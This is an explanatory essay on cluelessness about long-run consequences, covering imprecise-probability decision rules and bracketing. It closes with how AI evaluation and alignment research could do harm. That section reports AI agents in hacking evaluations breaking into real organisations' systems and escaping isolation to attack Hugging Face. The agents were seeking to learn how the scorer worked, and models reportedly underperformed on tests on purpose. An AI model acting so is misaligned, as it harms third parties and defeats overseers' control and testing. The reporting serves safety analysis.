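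Incomparable options also expose people to bad sequences of trades. A funder who holds the improved Bold has no impartial reason to refuse to swap it for doing nothing, or to refuse to then swap doing nothing for the original Bold. After these two acceptable trades, she has something worse than she started with under every probability in her set. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes that what she should do at each stage depends only on the options still ahead of her, which he finds less plausible than his normative premise. If she rejects the assumption, she can refuse the second trade because of what she gave up in the first. Followers of REU can defend themselves similarly, by sticking to a plan, so the defence is no worse for her than for them.

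### Track records and rules of thumb

People often make sensible decisions without tracing every consequence, by relying on general lessons, such as keeping options open, and on judgement that has served them well. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and one critic in DiGiovanni's summary argues that similar thinking should give us better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good.

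DiGiovanni accepts that intuition can be trustworthy when we understand well how a strategy works and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. He thinks neither condition holds for total consequences. Nobody gets feedback on them, and the history of trying to improve the far future consists largely of discovering considerations that reverse earlier conclusions, as in Bostrom's discussion of nanotechnology. Relying on a general lesson doesn't solve the problem, because we would need some reason to think that following it leads to better total consequences.

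A track record is more helpful the more it narrows the range of plausible accuracies. Suppose an adviser guesses the sign of a project correctly with probability a, and her mistakes do as much harm as her successes do good. The expected value of following her advice is 2a - 1 times the stakes, so if a is 0.55, it is a tenth of the stakes. But if her record is in forecasting elections, which is only loosely relevant, and a could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.6, the expected value could be anywhere from -0.1 to +0.2 times the stakes. Her record then settles the sign only if we can rule out that she is worse than chance.

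Another critic, Richard Ngo, objects that everyday choices also involve unforeseen possibilities and vague models, yet we are presumably not clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. Two options become incomparable when comparing them depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details, which happens much less often when we choose a route to work. This threshold is reasonable, but the empirical premise then depends on a judgement about how coarse our knowledge is, and people who know the same facts may judge differently.

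Some critics reject the demand for justification. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the worry to radical scepticism about the external world, and notes that if we had to prove our beliefs to a sceptic, we would have almost none left. DiGiovanni's summary considers the related view that some actions are so obviously better than others that any argument otherwise must be mistaken. He replies that we can't simply see which action has better total consequences, because that requires weighing an enormous number of effects.

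The comparison with scepticism is most persuasive against worries that rest on a bare possibility, such as the worry about the old lady and the dictator. It is less persuasive about bednets, because demographers and economists can offer evidence both that population growth helps and that it harms, whereas a sceptic about the external world offers no evidence that the table in front of you is an illusion.

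### The 2026 essay competition

The EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists, invited people to criticise DiGiovanni's argument and published selected essays during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself.

Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500 for an essay about third options and coin tosses. Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name Impartial Partially shared second place and received $1,500 each. Vinding argues that justification comes in degrees. Impartial Partially defends a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about. The judges did not award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry, and that prize remains open. They saw some promise in the winning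 essays, but Aldred and Tremlett report that their minds "have not been significantly changed".

That verdict is only modest evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own work and Mogensen had already published a related argument. Vinding entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review would be fairer. The judges explained their doubts in detail, though, so readers can assess their reasons.

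### Does justification come in degrees?

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) accepts that our probabilities may be imprecise but argues against the maximality rule. Suppose a group of beings will be tortured for life. You can do nothing, which certainly won't help, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Because the expected value is negative at one end of the range, the maximality rule doesn't favour acting. Vinding finds this absurd, because a single probability assignment on which acting is very slightly worse blocks a preference that all the others overwhelmingly support.

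The rule is also too sensitive to small changes in the limits of the probability range. If the funder thinks Bold's chance of harm lies between 0.05 and 0.19, Bold is better than doing nothing under every assignment, since its lowest EV is +0.5. If she raises the upper limit to 0.21, its lowest EV is -0.5 and the comparison becomes indeterminate. But someone who can't justify a precise probability can hardly justify a precise limit. The verdict therefore depends on the kind of arbitrary number that defenders of imprecise credences reject precise probabilities to avoid.

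Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. As a simple illustration, he measures how far a project's range of EVs lies above zero when it includes zero:

Degree = (highest EV + lowest EV) / (highest EV - lowest EV)

The result runs from -1 to 1. Bold's range of -2.5 to 7.5 gives 5/10 = 0.5. Adding a sure +1 raises its degree to 0.7, so a small improvement now makes a difference to the result. The bednets' range of -3 to +5 gives 0.25. Greater doubt about population would lower that figure gradually but never cancel the benefit to the children.

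The formula has a cost, however. For Bold, it is positive exactly when the midpoint of the possible chances of harm is below 0.2. It therefore gives the same sign as averaging the two extreme estimates, the step that the funder with imprecise credences had refused to take. Clifton raises another problem. To compare two options, Vinding subtracts the midpoint of one range from the midpoint of the other, and this comparison can reverse when we add the same background consequences to both. Vinding gives an example with four probability assignments:

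| Assignment | A | B | Background | A with background | B with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Second | -1 | 0 | -1 | -2 | -1 |
| Third | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | -1 | -2 | 1 | 0 | -1 |

At first A's midpoint is 0 and B's is -1, so A ranks higher. Adding the background makes A's midpoint -1 and B's 0, so the ranking reverses. But the background doesn't change the difference between A and B in any row, so it is hard to see why it should change the ranking. Vinding replies that such reversals happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking, and that he doesn't claim to have found the best graded rule.

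Mogensen was unsure how to understand degrees here, since whether to prefer A to B looks like a yes-or-no question. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the attack on maximality but thinks the indeterminacy will come back. If both ends of a range are so vague that we can't say whether the good end is further from zero than the bad end, the degree itself has no clear sign. Vinding expects this indeterminacy in far fewer cases than under maximality. His essay gives good reason to doubt that a single assignment that disagrees with the rest should block every preference. It doesn't show that real projects usually have a degree clearly above zero, which he would need to answer DiGiovanni's empirical premise.

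### Third options and coin tosses

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts the maximality rule for the sake of argument and tries to show that it supports some preferences after all. Suppose you are so clueless about a claim, X, that your set of probabilities for X includes some below 1% and some above 99%. You can choose an option that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain.

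Neither bet has a higher EV than the safe option under every probability, because each is worth less than one life at one end of the range. DiGiovanni's normative premise then implies that you aren't justified in preferring either bet to the safe option. But whatever the probability of X, at least one of the bets is worth 50 lives or more, so the safe option is never the best of the three. Thornley thinks it would be wrong to choose the safe option, and takes this as evidence against the premise. A defender could reply that the two bets together rule out the safe option, even though neither is better than it individually. That would save the premise, but it would mean that justified preferences between pairs aren't always enough to determine what to choose.

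Now add a fair coin. You bet on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. If p is the probability of X, the EV is

0.5 × 100p + 0.5 × 100(1 - p) = 50

This is 50 lives whatever p is, so tossing the coin beats the safe option under every probability in the set. You should prefer it even under the maximality rule. Thornley then cites a general result. Under fairly mild conditions, if an option isn't the best under any probability in the set, some lottery over the other options beats it under all of them. A single real option of this kind would refute the claim that we are never justified in preferring one action to another.

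Thornley's candidate is giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. He argues that for this to be the best available action, it would have to do more good than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and he doubts that any amount of reflection could make someone believe that. A commenter pointed out that reflection might still show all three gifts to be equally good, in which case $5 could be tied for best. Thornley appears to accept that his test fails. He instead asks directly whether reflection could make a particular gift seem at least as good as every alternative. He thinks it couldn't in his example, but concedes that this is much harder to check.

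Clifton calls the argument "really neat" but isn't persuaded. He thinks that being best under one probability assignment is very weak support for an action, since the same action may be terrible under another. He also dislikes that the preference for tossing the coin disappears once the coin lands. If it lands heads, you hold a bet on X, and you had no justified preference for that bet over saving one life.

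Tossing a coin between two projects can settle the sign of the expected value (EV) as well as the ranking. Suppose a charity that provides contraception does +1 of direct good and has the opposite effect on population to the bednets. Its EV is 11 - 20q, which falls from +5 to -3 as q rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Neither charity is clearly better than doing nothing, but tossing a coin between them has an EV of +1 for every value of q. This works only because the two population effects are equal and opposite and the funder knows it. If contraception also changed a country's politics in ways that nobody had thought of, tossing the coin would halve the expected size of those effects but wouldn't remove them.

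## How can one act if the sign is indeterminate?

A funder who has no justified view on whether Bold does good or harm must still fund it or turn it down. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing with a set of probability assignments, and most yield a choice even when Bold's sign is indeterminate. Under other proposals, altruists would set aside the effects they are clueless about, or spend money on learning more and on being better placed to act later.

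### Four rules for a set of probabilities

Suppose the evidence allows Bold's chance of success to lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.12 and Moderate's anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, in any combination. The chances of harm stay at 0.1, and the remaining probability goes to "no effect". Bold's EV is then 100 times its chance of success, minus 5, and Moderate's is 10 times its chance of success, minus 0.2.

| Option | Lowest EV | Highest EV | Largest regret |
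|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | -1 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Moderate | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Maximality permits an option unless some other option has a higher EV under every probability assignment. Moderate is always worth at least 1.8, which is more than Steady or doing nothing, so maximality rules both of those out. Bold could be up to 5.2 better than Moderate or up to 4.8 worse, so the funder may choose either. Maximality therefore forbids Steady, which certainly does good, but permits Bold, which could be worse than doing nothing. Under this rule, a clearly positive sign is neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to be permissible.

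Worst-case EV ranks each option by its lowest EV, so Moderate comes first. This is less extreme than looking only at the worst outcome. Moderate's worst outcome is -2, but its lowest EV is 1.8.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the highest and lowest EVs. If h is the weight on the highest, the scores are:

Bold: 7h - (1 - h) = 8h - 1

Moderate: 3.8h + 1.8(1 - h) = 2h + 1.8

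Bold wins once h is above about 0.47. The rule doesn't specify h, so someone slightly more optimistic than the funder could use the same rule and make the opposite choice.

An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best one available, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Bold's largest regret is 3.8 - (-1) = 4.8, when its chance of success is 0.04 and Moderate's is 0.4. Moderate's largest regret is 7 - 1.8 = 5.2, when Bold's chance is 0.12 and Moderate's is 0.2, so the rule picks Bold. But if the upper limit on Bold's chance were 0.115 instead of 0.12, Moderate's largest regret would be 4.7 and the rule would pick Moderate. Like maximality, minimax regret can therefore depend on an arbitrary limit.

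### Extremes, middles and menus

In *Tough enough*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that these rules give a few probability assignments too much influence. Vinding makes the same objection to maximality. A rule that permits only options that are best under every assignment would be too strict, because it would permit nothing here.

Worst-case EV and the Hurwicz rule ignore everything between the extremes. For example, the value of two tax policies might depend on whether market conditions are bad, middling or good, with no limits on how likely each is. One policy is worth 1, 6 and 7 in the three conditions, and the other is worth 1.1, 1.2 and 7.1. Both rules rank the second policy higher, whatever the value of h, although it is worth 4.8 less in middling conditions and only 0.1 more in the others.

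A different problem with minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone adds a project that bets against Bold's methods. It is worth 5 if Bold's chance of success is 0.04, and its value falls steadily to -3 as that chance rises to 0.12. Bold's largest regret is now 6, because the new project does that much better than Bold when the chance is 0.04. Moderate's is still 5.2, so the rule switches from Bold to Moderate. The new project's own largest regret is 10, so the rule does not select it.

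Comparing options two at a time would prevent this. Clifton suggests such a rule in his comments on the 2026 essay competition, which Aldred and Tremlett published. His rule uses the midpoint of the range of differences between two options. The difference between Bold and Moderate runs from -4.8 to 5.2, so the midpoint is 0.2 in Bold's favour. Clifton notes that the rule can produce cycles. Like Vinding's formula, it gives the same verdict as averaging the extreme estimates, here chances of success of 0.08 and 0.3.

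### Good enough under most assumptions

Researchers who advise on long-term policy often favour robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision*, describe it as asking what outcome would be good enough, then seeking the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. The approach is closely associated with Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts simulate many possible futures and see where each policy does badly. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of flood walls, where analysts can use early results to find new designs and see which differences between futures matter.

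Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. The researchers measured each policy's regret under 1,611 combinations of assumptions. They found that the combination was preferable to the tax alone if there was at least a moderate probability of severe climate damage and at least a moderate probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. People can use this result without settling on exact probabilities, and those who disagree about the probabilities can see when their disagreement affects the choice of policy.

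In the running example, one can calculate the share of probability assignments under which each project's EV is good enough. The table gives equal weight to every value within the two ranges.

| Lowest acceptable EV | Bold | Moderate | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% |

Moderate does at least as well as the others until the threshold reaches about 2.73, where Bold overtakes it. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RAND literature on where to set the threshold. At a threshold of 1 or below, Steady ties with Moderate. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that satisficing could be only a necessary condition. A funder could then choose among the options that pass on other grounds, such as discarding any that another option dominates, which would leave Moderate.

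One could instead count how often each project is best. Bold is best under 52.5% of the assignments and Moderate under 47.5%, so Bold wins. But suppose Bold comes in two nearly identical versions, each best in half the cases where the original was. Each version is then best under about 26% of the assignments, so Moderate wins. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which similar candidates split the vote, and see it as a reason to count how often a project is "good enough" instead of "best". With a threshold of 3 for "good enough", both versions of Bold would still rank above Moderate.

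Counting assignments also raises the suspicion that the weights given to them are really probabilities. If every value from 0.04 to 0.12 counts equally, the average is 0.08, and a funder who treats the weights as probabilities must give Bold an EV of 3. Mogensen and Thorstad offer the possible answer that if no single assignment in the set is correct, the weights can't be probabilities that an assignment is correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people, and they note that researchers in this field often speak of unknown probabilities, as if there were a correct assignment to discover. The answer is even less convincing when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

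The choice of weights also affects the result. If the funder gives equal weight to equal proportional changes, so that going from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as much as going from 0.08 to 0.12, Bold is best under only about 41% of the assignments. Her evidence gives her no reason to prefer one weighting to the other.

Robust satisficing has no track record for the far future because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the methods are recent and nobody has yet seen their long-run results. Simulations can reveal possibilities that analysts had overlooked, but some will always remain. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, every real project's total value has a huge range on both sides of zero, and the share of that range that is good enough will depend mostly on how one weights the values within it.

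### Setting aside what one is clueless about

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to make sense of a common reaction to cluelessness, which is to act on the effects one does understand. They illustrate it with a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, using invented values.

| Donation to | Child at risk of malaria | Child awaiting a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
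|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | 10 | 0 | -100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | -100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the money goes to Make-A-Wish and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to Against Malaria, because saving lives may increase the population. Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 6, and Against Malaria has one between -60 and 15. Maximality permits both. Bracketing sets aside future people, because it is indeterminate which donation is better for them, and favors Against Malaria because the benefit to the child it helps is 10, compared with 1 for the child Make-A-Wish helps.

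The main objection in principle is that incomparable options aren't tied, so, as Hedden argues, a further reason has no tie to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because their proposal is precisely that someone for whom neither option is clearly better gives us no reason either way. They defend bracketing by arguing that it gives the intuitive answer in examples like this one. That will not persuade someone who distrusts the intuition, especially since the future people in the example have far more at stake than the children.

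Setting people aside one at a time can also lead us to choose an option that is certain to produce less welfare. In the next example, nobody has any idea how likely claim X is to be true. The figures give the welfare of three people, in order.

| Option | If X is true | If X is false | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Option A is clearly better for the first person, but neither option is clearly better for the second or the third, since each may gain or lose depending on X. "Bottom-up" bracketing ignores the second and third people and chooses A, although B is certain to produce a higher total. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear, and ranks one option above another only if the comparisons for those groups don't conflict.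 Here the comparison is clear for all three people taken together, so the top-down version chooses B.

Impartial Partially's prize-winning essay from the 2026 competition defends the bottom-up version. According to DiGiovanni's summary, included in Aldred and Tremlett's report, the essay argues that our altruistic reasons come from individual people. The first person has a complaint if we choose B, and nobody else has a complaint either way, so we should choose A. DiGiovanni says the essay made him more favourable to this version.

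Mogensen wasn't convinced, because the verdict depends on how we identify people. Let "Twiggy" be whoever would have 20 if we chose B. We don't know whether Twiggy is the second or the third person, but A is certain to leave Twiggy with nothing. If we describe the group as the first person, Twiggy and the remaining person, the comparison is clear for each of them. Bottom-up bracketing then keeps all three and chooses B.

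### How should one divide up the effects?

The difficulty also arises without invented names. Suppose Bold also brings a sure benefit of 0.5 to people living nearby, and compare it with doing nothing. If its possible gains and harms would fall on the same later group, that group's expected benefit runs from -1 to 7. Bracketing sets the group aside and favours Bold because of the benefit to the neighbours. But if the gains would go to one group and the harms to another, with the same probabilities and total payoffs, the first group clearly benefits and the second clearly loses. Neither version of bracketing then gives a verdict.

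Sometimes this difference matters morally, since it can be worse to harm one group for the sake of another than to expose one group to both risks. But anyone who uses bracketing also has to decide what counts as a single beneficiary. For example, an operation might be certain to cause pain today but have unclear effects on the rest of the patient's life. Bracketing sets the patient aside if the unit is a whole life, but counts today's pain against the operation if the unit is a moment or a short episode. Kollin and colleagues think that episodes may be the right units, because one might want to set aside only part of what happens to someone. DiGiovanni also finds momentary selves more plausible than whole people as the source of our reasons.

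People who may never be born make the problem harder, as they did for scoring a gamble person by person. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing welfare within regions of space and time instead, which doesn't require knowing who lives there. This is easier to apply, but it fits poorly with the idea that our reasons come from individuals, because a region has no interests.

DiGiovanni doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will tell us what to do in practice. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. If we can say for each person whether the donation seems good or bad, bracketing doesn't let us set these people aside, and we still don't know how to weigh the two groups against each other.

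Both versions of bracketing can produce cycles too, because different comparisons set aside different people. These cycles expose anyone who follows them to losing trades, as incomparability does. Kollin and colleagues avoid such trades by judging whole plans. They first discard any plan that ordinary EV comparisons clearly rule out at some stage, then apply bracketing to the rest. This sometimes requires choosing an option that bracketing would rank lower in a direct comparison.

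If bracketing works, it favours near-term projects, since we usually know more about their effects. A defender of long-term projects might answer that some events, such as extinction, would permanently settle the future's value. Kollin and colleagues reply that we can know how good or bad such an event would be without knowing whether a particular project makes it more likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

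### Paying to find out

A funder who can't tell whether Bold is better than Moderate might pay for a study before choosing. Suppose the study would reveal both projects' true chances of success, and she would then fund whichever has the higher expected value. The study's price is in the same units as the projects' value.

| Rule | Choice without the study | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
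| Worst-case EV | Moderate | 0 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Bold | 1.4 |
| Minimax regret | Bold | 4.8 |
| Maximality | Bold or Moderate | 4.8, but paying is never required |

Worst-case EV gives no reason to pay for the study. In the worst case, Bold's chance of success is low and Moderate's is 0.2, so the study would only lead the funder to choose Moderate, which she would have chosen anyway. Under minimax regret, the study is worth a lot because it removes any chance of picking the wrong project. Maximality permits her to buy the study at up to the same price, but also to skip it, since under some assignments it would change nothing. So doing more research isn't a neutral response to indeterminacy, because the four rules disagree about whether it is worth paying for.

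The study also has side effects. Kollin and colleagues cite worries that research on new pathogens could help someone make a biological weapon, and that drawing attention to catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm. If the study's side effects could be worth anything from -10 to +10, minimax regret still recommends it, but only if it costs less than 2.4. If the range is -13 to +8, the rule rejects the study even if it is free. The funder would need to know a good deal about the side effects to tell these ranges apart, and she lacked that kind of knowledge about Bold.

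A study can also answer only some of her questions. It might measure how often projects like Bold succeed, which would help if that was her main doubt. But it can't measure total consequences, so research is most useful when the sign depends on a few measurable quantities.

Bracketing may undervalue research as well. Kollin and colleagues suspect that their approach won't always recommend gathering information that would make a comparison clear, even when doing so seems obviously right. In a discussion of *Bracketing cluelessness*, a less technical account of the theory, a commenter points out that the value of information can get bracketed away. If the prospects of the people who would benefit from a discovery are unclear, the funder sets those people aside before counting what the discovery could do for them.

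### Keeping options open and building capacity

Waiting is one way to learn without paying for a study. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a measure of flexibility that the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed in 1972: the share of acceptable long-run plans that remain possible after a first decision. Suppose a plan is acceptable if its EV is certain to be at least 1, as is true of Steady and Moderate. A funder who waits, keeping her money, can still choose either plan and scores 1, while one who funds Moderate has only that plan left and scores 0.5.

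By this measure, she would never have a reason to spend the money, since spending it can only reduce the number of plans left. Waiting is worth the delay only if she expects to learn something or find better projects. The measure also assumes that she can already tell which plans are acceptable, which she can't do if she is clueless about every plan's total consequences.

Capacity building means investing in skills, institutions or money that people can later use for many purposes. Vinding's competition essay recommends expanding flexible resources, along with research to refine our estimates. Added capacity does good only to the extent that the people who use it do good. For example, suppose a grant costs as much as one project but later raises enough money to fund two. If that money goes to Moderates, the grant is worth 3.6 to 7.6, which is twice the value of funding one Moderate now under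 every assignment. If it goes to Bolds, the grant is worth anywhere from -2 to 14.

If those people knew both projects' true chances of success, they would fund the better project twice, and the grant would be worth 3.6 to 14. A funder who expects this can reasonably prefer capacity to either project. But she needs reason to think that the people with the money will know more, will still share her aims, and won't be outbid for the skills she has paid for. If they are as clueless about total consequences as she is, giving them twice the money only doubles both the possible good and the possible harm.

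## How could evaluation and alignment research do harm, and what is the evidence?

Rethink Priorities' grant model can make an AI safety fund look good or harmful, but the documents behind it don't explain how an AI safety grant would do harm. Much AI safety work is either evaluation or alignment research, and each could backfire in several ways. Researchers have observed or measured some of these, but have only arguments for others.

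Evaluation measures what AI systems can do and what they tend to do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides it into three kinds of test. Capability tests push a model to its limits, propensity tests record how it behaves by default, and control tests check whether safeguards still work when a model tries to get around them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. For example, an evaluator might find that a model deceives its users, and an alignment researcher would then try to train one that doesn't.

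### Warnings, and what developers do with them

Evaluation does good mainly by warning developers that a model is dangerous, so that they can delay its release, guard it better or stop work on it. Grey and Segerie describe company policies that, as of 2025, required stricter safeguards when tests revealed more dangerous abilities.

Outside evaluators can also inform the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Until now, AI companies have supplied most information of this kind.

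People can still disagree about whether a result should count as a warning, and if a threshold is vague enough, a developer can get an alarming result and report that nothing has changed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's later decision that its Mythos 5.2 model doesn't cross a threshold for autonomy, given the speed-up that METR had just reported. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though thezvi thinks the two are close in ability.

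Whether a test does good also depends on what the developer does when a model passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 models are dangerous and that a developer's ordinary caution would stop 50 of them from doing damage. A new test detects 40 of the 100. If the developer stays just as careful with models that pass, its caution stops half of the 60 that the test misses, for a total of 70. If it drops that caution when a model passes, it stops only 40, which is 10 fewer than without the test.

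None of these works measures how much developers relax after a good result, so that part of the worry about false reassurance is supported only by argument. But there is plenty of evidence that good results can mislead.

### Scores that reassure too easily

As Grey and Segerie point out, a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The evaluator may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have underperformed. Researchers have made language models do badly on tests for dangerous abilities while still scoring normally on general tests.

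A simple fault in the scoring can also produce a good result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether recorded actions by AI agents are unsafe. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record:

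F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

Wang and colleagues also ran 18 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on three safety benchmarks for agents and got three different rankings. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising safe records in R-Judge, where it got 4% right. The benchmarks test different things, so their rankings needn't agree, but a developer can report only the one that makes its model look best.

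Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing can also rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept were often only weakly correlated. Some of the benchmarks may be bad, or a word like "bias" may cover several properties. Either way, a model's good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that it would do well on the others.

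Some safety scores mostly track general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, had rank correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with this score, where 100% means the same order and 0% means no relation. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore raise its alignment score just by training a bigger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

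The problem remains two years later, at least for bias. Desai and colleagues found that one measure, BBQ-accuracy, tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. However, the link with capability depends on how a test is scored. In Wang and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between R-Judge and a general knowledge test was 0.71 when the score counted both safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when it counted only the safe ones. These studies show that developers could mislead people with safety scores, but they don't measure how many people are misled or how much less careful those people become.

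### Results that show developers what to improve

Benchmarks influence research as well as measuring it. Grey and Segerie give the example of image recognition, where each new dataset gave researchers a harder goal once they had solved the last one. A test of a dangerous ability might do the same. Someone trying to make a model better at hacking, or at automating AI research, could use the test to find out which training methods work.

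Anthropic has acted as if this risk were real. The company redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that full publication might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

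This is evidence that people close to the research take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure the risk. McCandlish also says the information was commercially sensitive, so the company had a reason to withhold it even if publication would have been harmless. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how much sooner the unredacted report would let a competitor reach some ability, and nobody in this exchange gives a figure. Redacting an evaluation makes it less helpful to competitors but also gives outsiders less reason to trust a reassuring conclusion, so reducing one danger increases the other.

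### Accidents during testing

Evaluations can also do harm directly, and have already done so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking ability. Each test asked the model to find hidden information in a fictional setting. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment.

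| Model | What it did | Once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its live data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
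| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed an accident. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incidents, it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The post also mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

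The first three incidents came from six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the runs searched. But this rate is a poor guide to the risk, because all four incidents happened in tests built by the same firm. One mistake about internet access exposed many runs at once, so the runs were not independent.

The accident at OpenAI involved many more agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days at the company. On 8 July, OpenAI began a hacking evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, running their own code on its servers and moving through its infrastructure.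 OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day as this report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. The outside investigators looked at the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's planned fixes were outside their scope.

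Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to check its outside partners more thoroughly and to monitor transcripts continuously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. METR (2026) made an initial search of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside.

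Outside evaluators also gained more access, partly because of concern about companies' influence over their reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of misaligned behaviour using only its internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a newer arrangement, announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees access broadly like that of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

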